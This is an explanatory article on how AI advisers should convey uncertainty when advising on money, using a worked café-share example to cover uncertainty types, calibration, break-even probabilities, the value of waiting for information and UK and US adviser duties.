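# How AI advisers should communicate uncertainty when their advice drives financial decisions

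## What is an AI adviser uncertain about when someone asks about money?

An AI adviser here means any AI system that a person uses to make a financial decision, whether or not a firm sells its output as advice. Banks and investment firms built some of them for this purpose. Others are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which no financial regulator has authorised to give advice. People ask both kinds whether to buy, sell, borrow, insure or retire. The answers are rarely certain, and how an adviser should express uncertainty depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

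Suppose a person with £60,000 of savings asks a chatbot whether to pay £50,000 for a share in a café, which they would have no way to resell. The chatbot estimates a 60% chance that the share will be worth £110,000 in five years, and otherwise nothing. The average of those outcomes is £66,000, which is more than the price, but by the same estimate the buyer has a 40% chance of being left with only £10,000. The 60% reflects several kinds of uncertainty, some of which would shrink if somebody read the lease or asked the buyer a question.

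### Chance, missing knowledge and the client

Even someone who had read every document about the café could not tell whether a rival will open across the road in the third year. This is outcome uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatoric. Research today cannot remove it, because the future could turn out in more than one way. The buyer will learn the outcome only after paying.

Knowledge uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in what the adviser knows, and more information could reduce it. The chatbot may not have the café's accounts, or may have a tax rate or a deadline wrong. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) trace the contrast between chance and missing knowledge back to Blaise Pascal, who worked with Fermat on how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, and soon afterwards treated belief in God as a wager on a fact that is already either true or false.

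Client uncertainty is about the person asking. The adviser may not know whether the £60,000 is everything they own, whether they have debts, children or a secure job, or how they would cope with losing most of the money. Asking the client often reduces this uncertainty, but reading more about cafés does not.

One tax bill can involve all of these. Suppose the café succeeds, the buyer eventually receives £110,000, and the £60,000 gain falls under UK capital gains tax. The government's page *Capital Gains Tax rates and allowances* lists rates of 18% and 24% for individuals from 6 April 2026, depending on their taxable income, and 18% for gains that qualify for Business Asset Disposal Relief, which is for people who sell a business or a stake in one. A year earlier the rate under that relief was 14%, according to *Business Asset Disposal Relief* in the manual of HMRC, the UK tax authority. Leaving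 allowances aside, the bill would be £8,400 at 14%, £10,800 at 18% and £14,400 at 24%. Today's rates are a matter of knowledge, and the adviser can look them up. The buyer's income is a client fact. The rates in 2031 are outcome uncertainty, because no government has set them yet.

This kind of knowledge also goes out of date quickly. On 28 October 2026 the UK government announced a 10% "founders' relief" on capital gains, with a lifetime limit of £10 million (Investment Week, *Government sets out lifetime 'founders' relief' on CGT up to £10m*, 2026). The headline rates did not change, despite rumours of a rise (Professional Adviser, *CGT headline rates untouched following speculation*, 2026). If a model's training data ended that summer, it may include the rumours but not what the government decided.

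Testers have found errors like these in chatbots' answers. Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five AI tools in 2026. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT directed the tester to a pensions service that no longer exists. In *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, Jenkin describes asking the free version of ChatGPT in March 2026 how much of a saver's money the Financial Services Compensation Scheme protects if a bank fails. ChatGPT answered £85,000, although the limit had risen to £120,000 more than three months earlier, and it gave the right figure only after Jenkin demanded the source. The mistake would not harm the café buyer, whose £60,000 is covered under either limit, but it might prompt someone with £100,000 in one bank to move money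 unnecessarily.

Google objected that the Which? test's 15 queries were too few to be representative, which is fair if the aim is to estimate an error rate. OpenAI replied that its own tests of ChatGPT with web search switched on gave different results. That fits the diagnosis, because if looking something up changes the answer, the doubt came from a lack of knowledge.

Uncertainty about the client needs a different remedy, which is to ask the client, but a single confidence score doesn't show when to ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a shopping request for "a shirt". Confidence may be low because many shirts look alike, in which case the system should proceed with care, or because the shopper never gave a size, in which case it should ask. Matsnev has the model report two numbers, one for its confidence in the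 next action and one for its doubt about whether the request is complete. When Which? asked how much a person could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit, while Gemini and Google's AI Overviews at first asked only for salary.

Asking doesn't always help, because clients may not know the answer. The café buyer can probably state their rent but may have little idea how they would take a £50,000 loss. Clients can also be wrong about the rules. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes an earlier test where researchers asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" (an ISA is a tax-free savings or investment account). The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and offered advice that could have led the saver to break the rules. Although the false figure came from the client,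 the adviser needed to know the rules to catch it.

### One percentage, different states of knowledge

The café's 60% chance of success could come from records showing that six in ten comparable cafés succeed, with nothing more to learn about this one. Or success could depend entirely on whether the lease runs for the full five years, and the chatbot, which hasn't seen the lease, thinks there is a 60% chance that it does. Someone could then settle the question in an afternoon by reading the lease. In a more realistic case between these two, the café has a 90% chance if the lease is long and a 30% chance if it is short, and both are equally likely. The overall chance is still 60%, but reading the lease would change the estimate to 90% or 30%.

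Researchers have a formula for this split. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, discuss a standard version, which in simplified notation reads:

$$H(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(y \mid \theta)\right] + I(y;\theta)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a sure thing and 1 bit for a fair coin, $y$ is the café's success or failure, and $\theta$ is the unknown lease. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after reading the lease, and the second is the amount that reading it would remove. A 60% chance has an entropy of 0.971 bits. This is all outcome uncertainty in the case with the industry records, and all knowledge uncertainty in the case where the lease decides everything. In the intermediate case, 0.675 bits are outcome uncertainty and 0.296 are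 knowledge uncertainty, so the lease accounts for about 30% of the total.

Kirchhof and colleagues doubt that this division holds up for chatbots. Researchers disagree about the definitions. When everything depends on the lease, some would call the knowledge uncertainty maximal, while others would call it almost zero because only two possibilities remain. Estimates of the two quantities also tend to move together. In work by Mucsányi and colleagues that they cite, the rank correlations ran from 0.8 to 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so there is little hope of measuring the two separately in a model. The boundary also shifts during a conversation. Doubt about the lease is reducible as long as the chatbot can ask for it, but becomes irreducible for practical purposes once the seller refuses to show it.

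These objections count against printing two precise numbers beside an answer. They are much weaker against using the distinction to guide action, and Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful for conveying which uncertainty an analyst intends to reduce. A buyer about to sign can use the distinction by asking what anyone could still find out, from whom, and whether it would change the estimate.

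How an adviser frames uncertainty may also affect what clients do. *Investor Behavior Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* reports that investors who see the stock market as knowable are more likely to seek expert guidance, while those who see it as random are more likely to diversify. Changing only the type of chart shifted these views. Charts of absolute share prices made the market seem more knowable and raised willingness to pay for advice, while charts of the change from one period to the next encouraged diversification. According to ERIM's *Two Faces of Subjective Uncertainty*, the abstract of a research talk, phrases such as "I am 80% sure that" signal a gap in the speaker's knowledge. A chatbot that answers "I am 60% sure the café will succeed" may therefore lead the buyer to look for a better-informed adviser, even if no adviser could do better than 60%.

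### Calibration, prediction intervals and coverage

One café's success or failure can't show whether the 60% was accurate, so a check needs many forecasts. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a chatbot gives 100 small businesses a 60% chance each and about 60 succeed, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 45 succeed, it is overconfident. Matsnev uses a common summary called expected calibration error, which groups forecasts by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 45 of those 100 businesses succeed, as do 85 of another 100 that the chatbot gave a 90% chance. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 10 points.

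A chatbot can be well calibrated even if it has very little information. If 60% of all cafés succeed, a chatbot that gives every café a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its answers can't help anyone choose between cafés.

For an amount, such as next year's profit, an adviser needs to give a range as well as a probability. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. The chatbot might give a 90% prediction interval of £5,000 to £40,000 for the café's profit next year. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside an adviser's prediction intervals. If the chatbot gives 50 such intervals and 45 contain the true profit, coverage is 90%, matching the stated probability. If only 30 do, coverage is 60% and the intervals are far too narrow. An adviser can also raise coverage just by making every interval very wide, so intervals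 should be judged on width too.

An interval can mislead when only two outcomes are possible. The café share will be worth either £110,000 or nothing, and neither outcome has a 90% chance, so any 90% interval has to include both. "Between £0 and £110,000" would be accurate, but it would wrongly suggest that the share could be worth something in between.

### What makes a decision costly and hard to reverse

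The same 60% would matter far less if the buyer were risking £50 or could sell the share next week. The share of wealth at risk determines how much a mistake hurts, and the café takes 83% of this person's savings. Exit costs are the money and time needed to undo the choice. A deadline limits how much the buyer can learn before choosing, and legal finality determines whether a later change of mind has any legal effect. The table compares the café with some familiar UK decisions.

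| Decision | Share of wealth | Exit costs | Deadline | Legal finality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annuity purchase: swapping pension savings for a lifelong income | Often most of a pension pot | Usually no exit after a short cancellation period | Quotes lapse, typically within weeks | Near total |
| Pension transfer: giving up a guaranteed workplace pension for a pot of money | Often the largest asset apart from a home | Schemes rarely take a member back | The offered value usually stands for three months | Near total |
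| House purchase | Often more than all the buyer's savings, because of the mortgage | Resale is possible, with tax, fees and months of waiting | Depends on the seller and the lender | In England and Wales, binding once the parties exchange contracts |
| Monthly fund contribution, outside a pension | Usually a small slice of income | Low: a sale takes days, at the market price | None | None for future months |
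| Café share | 83% of savings | No exit | None stated | Total once the buyer pays |

Someone who invests monthly for five years makes 60 small decisions, each with newer information, and can stop after any of them. If the adviser misreads a fund charge, the investor loses a few months of fees. The annuity buyer and the café buyer choose only once, so any mistake the adviser made that day stays in the decision.

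A chatbot's figures for stamp duty, the tax on buying property, may be out of date. Investment Week's *Key takeaways from Healey's first Budget* (2026) lists stamp duty reform among the topics of the October 2026 Budget. A buyer who relies on old figures can renegotiate or walk away if they spot the mistake before exchanging contracts. After exchange, walking away usually means losing the deposit.

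### How many people ask, and what they believe

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change consumer finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) reports an online survey by the research firm Yonder, carried out in April 2026, of 5,026 UK adults with everyday bank accounts. Two-thirds used AI for some purpose. Among the 92% who did at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or investing, 16% used AI to help.

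People used AI more for harder decisions. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research* reports that about a third of people shopping for pensions or investments used it, as did nearly half of the small minority seeking debt advice. Of those using AI for financial tasks, 72% had it summarise or explain information and 61% had it suggest what to do. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% compared the AI's answer with other sources, while 14% to 25% said they followed its suggestion.

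Other surveys give very different figures. A Lloyds Bank study that Jenkin cites found that 53% of UK adults used AI tools to help with savings; Yonder's figure was 12% of those who manage savings. Which? found in September 2025 that 17% of UK adults relied on AI for financial advice. The surveys differ too much in sample and wording for these figures to show a trend. There is even less evidence of losses. PBS News' *Take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. However, the survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform with a commercial interest in the result.

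How much people trust AI depends heavily on the task. In the Yonder survey, 75% of AI users trusted AI tools to explain things clearly and 71% trusted them to give useful guidance, but only 27% trusted them to admit when they don't know something and 23% to avoid misleading information. Among all adults, 26% considered tools like ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice, compared with 57% of people who already used AI for their finances.

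Mills sorts the respondents into four groups, according to their confidence in using AI and their awareness of its limits:

- Sceptics (43%) lack confidence and distrust AI's account of its own limits.
- The Cautious (31%) share that distrust but feel confident using the tools.
- Optimists (19%) are confident and trusting.
- The Over reliant (7%) are trusting but unsure of their own ability.

Trust here means only that the respondent expects AI to admit when it doesn't know something, to avoid misleading information, or both. Optimists and the Over reliant together make up 26% of adults. They are probably the most likely to assume a chatbot is confident when it doesn't state its uncertainty.

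Many people also misunderstand what protection they have. Yonder asked what people could do if something went wrong after they took investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to redress. Among people who used AI for personal finance, the group most exposed to bad answers, 41% picked at least one protection that does not exist, compared with 21% of adults overall.

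The FCA ran a smaller survey of its own on 24 July 2026, covering 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, 32% wrongly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong, and 38% believed it is fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output. The last figure measures opinion about what is acceptable and does not show that 38% have made such a decision or would. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* blurred this distinction by describing the 38% as "happy making" such a decision.

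In the same FCA survey, 73% of respondents said AI can provide inaccurate information, and 86% understood the need to check its sources. If those percentages all refer to the full sample, at least 24% of respondents understood the need to check sources but still thought it fine to decide on the AI's output alone.

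## When does uncertainty change what the client should do?

Uncertainty matters to a decision only if it could change the choice, and most of what the adviser doesn't know about the café wouldn't change whether the client should buy it. To identify the doubts that could, the adviser has to compare its estimate of the chance of success with the break-even probability, the chance at which buying and not buying are equally good for this client. The break-even probability depends on the client's finances as well as on the café, so two people considering the same café can need different advice.

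### Three clients, one estimate

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A buyer with £60,000 who pays £50,000 ends up with £120,000 if the café succeeds and £10,000 if it fails. At a 60% chance of success the average is £76,000, which is £16,000 better than keeping the savings. (These sums leave out tax and discounting, the usual reduction for money that arrives later.)

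Doctors face a similar choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the formula that Pauker and Kassirer devised for it:

$$p^* = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

$B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For the café, $B$ is the £60,000 profit from a success and $H$ is the £50,000 loss from a failure. $B/H$ is therefore 1.2, and the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 1.2), or about 45%. Someone who cares only about expected value should buy if the chance of success is higher than that.

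Few people whose total wealth is £60,000 should reason that way, because losing £50,000 would hurt them more than gaining £60,000 would help. Expected utility accounts for this by replacing each sum of money with a measure of how much the client values having it, then taking the average. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes expected utility as the only known theory of choice that meets every formal axiom of rationality. A common assumption, proposed by Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, is that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of utility, whether from £10,000 to £20,000 or from £60,000 to £120,000.

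For the client with £60,000, success doubles their wealth, a gain of ln 2, or 0.69. Failure cuts their wealth to a sixth of its current level, a loss of ln 6, or 1.79. With those figures as $B$ and $H$, the break-even probability is 72%. A client with £100,000 would end up with £160,000 or £50,000, a gain of 0.47 or a loss of 0.69, so their break-even probability is just under 60%.

| Client | Break-even probability | If the chance is 50% | If it is 60% | If it is 70% |
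|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about expected value | 45% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| Has £60,000, logarithmic utility | 72% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| Has £100,000, logarithmic utility | 60% | Don't buy | Too close to call | Buy |

A 60% chance can therefore make buying the right choice, the wrong choice or a close call, depending on the client. A ten-point error in the estimate would change the decision only for the client with £100,000. At 60%, buying is worth about £500 more to that client than not buying. If the true chance is 50%, buying is as bad for them as losing about £10,600 for certain.

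The client with £60,000 has more reason to worry about gaps in what the adviser knows about their finances. If they have another £40,000 that they forgot to mention, their break-even probability falls from 72% to 60%, and the answer changes from a clear no to a close call. Asking this client about their savings could improve the advice more than a better forecast would.

Tax can change the decision for one client and not another. If the adviser uses last year's 14% capital gains rate instead of today's 18%, the expected-value break-even is 49% instead of 50%. An estimate of 60% is above both, so the error doesn't change the advice. But for the client with £100,000, including tax at 18% raises the break-even probability from just under 60% to 63%, which is above the estimate and changes the answer from yes to no.

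Logarithmic utility is a convention, and many people are more cautious than it implies. Economists also use a function that assumes more caution, in which utility is minus one divided by wealth. With that function, the break-even probability is 91% for the client with £60,000 and 73% for the client with £100,000. The first client should still refuse, and the second, for whom the decision was close, should now refuse too. Measuring a client's attitude to risk is a separate problem, but it matters most for clients whose decisions are close.

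### Unequal mistakes and the weight of ruin

Break-even probabilities vary this much because the two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. Doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives both examples). A probability can't settle the decision until someone has judged how bad each mistake would be. Djulbegovic and colleagues do this by adding a weight for how much the patient minds the harm relative to the benefit. If a café buyer counts every pound lost as two, but otherwise cares only about expected value, the break-even probability rises from 45% to 62.5%, and a 60% chance is no longer enough.

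Insurance can be worth buying against an unlikely loss if the loss would be severe. Suppose someone has a £250,000 house and £50,000 in savings, and can insure the house against fire for £400 a year. On expected value alone, the policy is worth buying only if the yearly chance of losing the house exceeds 1 in 625. With logarithmic utility, the threshold falls to about 1 in 1,340. If the real chance is 1 in 1,000, the homeowner should buy the policy even though it loses money on average. An adviser that dismissed the insurance because a fire is very unlikely would be giving bad advice, even though it was right about the fire.

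Ruin deserves special weight because it limits what a person can do next. If the client with £60,000 made the café bet ten times in a row, staking five-sixths of their wealth each time at a 60% chance of success, each success would double their money and each failure would cut it to a sixth. The average result would be about £638,000, but the most likely score, six successes and four failures, would leave the client with about £3,000. A few very large winners account for the high average. Expected value is a sensible guide for a fund that spreads its money thinly over a thousand cafés, but not for a person who puts most of their savings into one.

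A client can often change the size of the stake more easily than the odds. If the seller would accept £25,000 for half the share, the break-even probability for the client with £60,000 would fall from 72% to 57%, so a 60% chance would be just enough to justify buying.

Logarithmic utility is too cautious when a client could lose everything. Someone with exactly £50,000 would have nothing left if the café failed, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so buying would be justified only if success were certain. Most people who lose their savings still have earnings, a pension or state support, and a sensible calculation would count those. But the last few thousand pounds do protect things like rent and food, so an adviser needs to know what the client would live on after a failure.

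### What is more information worth?

Information has value for a decision only if it might change what the client does. I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the argument in a form that fits on one line:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a U(a)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[U(a)\right]$$

On the left, the client learns something before picking the best action $a$, while on the right they pick one action now and keep it whatever turns out to be true. If learning is free, learning first is never worse on average, and it is better only if some possible finding would change the client's choice.

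Suppose that £3,000 buys an audit that settles whether the café will succeed. (No real audit could, but the perfect case sets an upper limit.) For someone who cares only about expected value, the sums are:

- **Buy now:** a 60% chance of gaining £60,000 and a 40% chance of losing £50,000, which averages £16,000.
- **Audit first:** a 60% chance that the audit is favourable and the client gains £60,000, and otherwise no purchase. That averages £36,000, or £33,000 after paying for the audit.

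A more realistic audit might be right 80% of the time. Out of 100 such cafés, 60 would succeed, and the audit would pass 48 of those. It would also wrongly pass 8 of the 40 failures. A client who bought only after a pass would gain £60,000 in 48 cases and lose £50,000 in 8, for an average gain of £24,800 across all 100 cafés, or £21,800 after the fee. That still beats buying now. Refusing when the audit fails a café is also right, because only 12 of those 44 cafés (27%) would have succeeded, well below the 45% break-even.

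An inaccurate audit can be worth nothing to the client even if it still provides some evidence. An audit that is right 64% of the time is better than a coin toss, but a bad report would lower the estimate only to about 45%. The client would be no worse off buying anyway, so the report isn't worth paying for. To justify a price of £3,000, the audit has to be right about 70% of the time.

The same method can be used to value reading the lease, which was equally likely to move the estimate to 90% or to 30%. The buyer can walk away if the estimate falls to 30%, so reading the lease raises the expected gain from £16,000 to £24,500 and is worth £8,500. If the 60% came from industry records alone, further research would be worth nothing.

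One condition of Good's theorem is that finding out doesn't alter the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. Similarly, a café buyer who asks for three weeks to inspect the accounts may find that somebody else has bought the share in the meantime.

People also pay for information that can't help them. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study in which Tversky and Shafir gave students a hypothetical choice about booking a holiday package. Students who did not yet know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than those who knew, and were willing to pay a small sum to postpone the decision. An adviser that recites every doubt could cause similar needless delay. A client whose break-even is 45% has no reason to wait because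 of a doubt that could move the estimate from 60% to 55%.

### When it pays to wait

The audit adds a third option besides buying and refusing. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies the public version of this problem, in which a government can develop a piece of land now or preserve it and decide later, but can't undo development. If the government expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a general theory of business investment on the idea in a 1994 book.

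Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 after costs, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. Being able to wait raises the chance of a price rise needed to justify building now from 20% to 88%.

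The same applies to the café. For a client who cares only about expected value, buying now is worth £110,000 × p − £50,000, where p is the chance of success, and getting a perfect audit first is worth £60,000 × p − £3,000. The option of an audit therefore raises the chance of success needed to justify buying now from 45% to 94%, and the audit is better than refusing outright at any chance above 5%. If the audit is right only 80% of the time, checking first is the best choice between about 22% and 71%. An estimate of 60% is inside both ranges, so "buy" is the wrong answer even for the client with the strongest case for buying.

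The value of waiting is what the client gains by keeping the choice open, which here is £33,000 minus £16,000, or £17,000. Economists have disagreed about what such a figure measures. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the environmental and business versions are equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes them. The environmental version is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, while the business version also subtracts the cost of waiting. In Pindyck's factory example, learning the price is worth about $114 and losing a year costs about $27, which leaves a net $86. In the café case the two versions agree, because the calculation includes no cost of delay beyond the audit fee.

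Traeger's separation is useful to an adviser because delay does have drawbacks in practice, and sellers often mention them. Suppose another buyer might take the share during the audit, and the client pays the £3,000 either way. With a perfect audit, waiting is still better unless the chance of losing the share exceeds 47%. With the 80% audit, the limit is 23%. A seller's claim that somebody else is interested therefore isn't enough to rule out an audit, although a credible rival offer might be.

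Waiting can help cautious clients too. The client with £60,000 should refuse the café today, since 60% is below the 72% they need. But paying for the perfect audit and buying only if it is favourable is as good to them as a guaranteed £87,800. Even with the 80% audit, this plan is worth a guaranteed £68,100, compared with the £60,000 they have now. "Not until you have had the accounts checked" would therefore be better advice than a flat "no".

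The OECD lists the opportunity to learn, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility, as a condition for delay to have this extra value. Someone who waits six months to see how they feel about the café, without reading or asking anything, may gain nothing. Economists also debate how general the effect is. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment that found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will take a less irreversible position today. In theory the effect can fail for some preferences when people choose how much to invest, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than economists had recognised. The original results are most secure for all-or-nothing purchases like the café.

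### When nobody can defend a probability

So far the 60% has been a reasonable estimate. If the café were the first of its kind, the adviser would have no comparable businesses to count and might have no good basis for any single number. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight called this uncertainty, to distinguish it from risk, which people can measure.

People treat known and unknown odds differently. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both choices, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely. This preference is called ambiguity aversion, and researchers still disagree about whether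 it is a mistake.

One way to decide without probabilities is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option with the least bad one. At worst, buying loses £50,000 and refusing changes nothing, so under this rule the client would refuse.

One objection is that this rule is far too cautious. It would reject the café even if everybody agreed it was almost certain to succeed, and it would reject the audit because the client could lose £3,000. It is also unclear which worst case should count. Another rule, minimax regret, looks at how much worse off each option could leave the client than the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option where that maximum shortfall is smallest. The client would miss out on £60,000 if they refused the café and it succeeded, and would lose £50,000 if they bought it and it failed, so under minimax regret they should buy.

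It is better to apply the worst-case rule to the range of probabilities that the evidence allows than to every conceivable outcome, because the rule then stays cautious but responds to evidence. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this approach its standard form in 1989. Suppose the adviser can defend any probability from 40% to 75%, and the client otherwise cares about expected value. At 40%, buying loses £6,000 on average, so the client should not buy yet. A perfect audit gains £21,000 on average at the same probability, so the client should pay for one. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 50% and 70%, and no audit was available, the same rule would let the client buy.

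This doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody has to choose the range. An adviser could avoid blame by widening it until every answer was no. Saying no can also have a bad worst case, as it does for the homeowner without insurance. A range is most useful for testing whether the uncertainty affects the decision. The client with £60,000 should not buy at any probability between 50% and 70%, so advising them doesn't require a theory of ambiguity. The decision is hard when the range includes the break-even probability and nobody can narrow it. In those cases, the more a failure would hurt the client, the stronger the case for using the low end of the range.

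### How reliable does the probability have to be?

If only some errors change decisions, it makes sense to judge an adviser's probabilities by the decisions people make with them. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call this decision calibration. Their definition compares two averages over many cases: the loss that people would expect if the predictions were right, and the loss that they actually suffer when they act on those predictions. In slightly simplified notation:

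$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}))\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat{p}))\right]$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the prediction, $\delta$ is the rule that turns it into an action, $\ell$ is the loss, $\hat{Y}$ is an outcome drawn from the prediction, and $Y$ is the actual outcome. The two sides must match for every decision-maker the guarantee covers. When they do, these decision-makers can't do better by acting on the predictions as if they had somebody else's losses, and they know their average loss in advance.

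Suppose an adviser gives 100 cafés a 60% chance of success and another 100 an 80% chance, and that 55 of the first group and 85 of the second succeed. The expected calibration error is 5 points. Clients who care only about expected value buy into all 200 and get the 140 successes they expected, because the errors cancel out. Clients with £60,000 buy only the cafés rated at 80%, and do slightly better than they expected. Clients with £100,000 also buy the cafés rated at 60%, which they should have refused because the actual success rate was 55%. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) measures miscalibration by the payoff that people lose by trusting a prediction. By this measure, the error costs the clients with £100,000 the equivalent of about £5,200 for each café they buy that was rated at 60%, and costs the other clients nothing.

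Ordinary confidence calibration, which checks how often a model's top answer is right, covers a much narrower set of choices. Zhao and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to decision calibration for people choosing only between giving an answer and saying "I don't know", which doesn't cover someone deciding whether to stake five-sixths of their savings. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) applies similar reasoning to trading, giving most weight to errors in the conditions where traders lose money, such as extreme markets and periods when trading is expensive.

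Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on a model that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories, for a hospital deciding whether to treat. Before the researchers adjusted the model's probabilities, the hospital's true losses were generally much greater than those probabilities implied. After the adjustment, the predicted and true losses almost matched. The decisions improved only slightly, so the main gain was that the hospital could estimate its losses more accurately.

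Two things limit how much this could help a café buyer. First, the guarantee is an average over many cases, and Zhao and colleagues warn against reading it as a promise to any one patient. An average is useful to a hospital that treats thousands of people, but the buyer makes this purchase once. Second, testing requires a lot of data. A tester would need the outcomes of about 2,300 similar cafés to estimate a success rate of about 60% to within two percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, and each outcome takes five years to arrive. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) proposes a measure that limits the harm from miscalibration and comes close to the best possible accuracy on small samples, but testers would still have to wait for the outcomes. An adviser that claims to know the chance is 60% rather than 57% is probably overstating its precision, which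 matters most to the client with £100,000.

### What the client needs to know

The client needs to know their break-even probability, which side of it the estimate falls on, and what could change that. "60% likely" supplies none of these, and it isn't a usable probability unless the adviser also says what counts as success and by when. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, which is about medicine, makes the similar point that a score of 0.82 is an 82% probability only if it has a defined outcome, a time horizon, a reference population and evidence that predictions match results.

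Stating the threshold often allows a plainer answer. EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, has to tell officials whether a food is safe, though its scientists can never be completely sure. It therefore defines how much certainty "safe" requires, and the scientists can then answer yes or no without qualification. Under EFSA's communication guidance, they should also make clear that the conclusion already accounts for the listed uncertainties, so that readers don't discount it further. An adviser could likewise give the client with £60,000 a firm no for today, even though it is quite unsure whether the café will succeed.

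The client's decision can change if either the estimate or the threshold changes. For the client with £60,000, a long lease would raise the estimate from 60% to 90%, well above their 72% threshold. Another £40,000 in savings would lower the threshold to about 60%, and a price below about £41,000 would make a 60% chance good enough. The client can act on this information, for example by asking for the lease or making a lower offer. A warning that the restaurant trade is unpredictable wouldn't help, because it suggests no action and the 60% estimate already includes that unpredictability. How much of this the adviser should say, and how to word it, depends on the stakes. For the client with £100,000, the adviser should say that the estimate is currently too close to the threshold to decide, and that the client should see the lease before paying.

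## What must a human adviser tell a client about uncertainty?

A human adviser who recommends the café share takes on legal duties, most of which relate to uncertainty. The adviser has to learn enough about the client and the café to justify the recommendation, and then explain the risks that would matter to this client. US and UK law don't generally require the adviser to state a probability of success. The duties are stricter when the client can't undo the decision. Whether any of them bind an AI adviser is a separate question.

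### What the adviser must find out first

US investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, explained this duty in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). An adviser must ask an ordinary client about their finances, experience, financial sophistication and goals. The adviser can generally rely on the answers, and isn't at fault if the client misled them.

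The adviser must also investigate the investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The SEC has taken action against advisers who recommended securities without such an investigation. An adviser who recommended the café share without asking to see the lease would be hard to defend, because the café's chances depend heavily on it.

No investigation can remove all uncertainty about how an investment will turn out, so under the SEC interpretation the adviser also has to consider whether the client is able and willing to tolerate the risks, and whether the possible benefits justify them. The adviser should also weigh how easily the client could sell and what exiting would cost, and should scrutinize high-risk products, such as thinly traded shares, more closely.

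Brokers, who arrange trades and often recommend them, follow a separate rule. Under eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, a broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs of a recommendation, and have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in this customer's best interest. The customer's profile includes their time horizon, risk tolerance and need for ready cash. The broker must also make written disclosures, including fees, conflicts of interest and any important limits on what the broker can recommend. That list does not separately include the chance that the investment will fail. According to SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by the US securities industry's trade body, firms can use standard documents such as prospectuses to help meet the disclosure duty.

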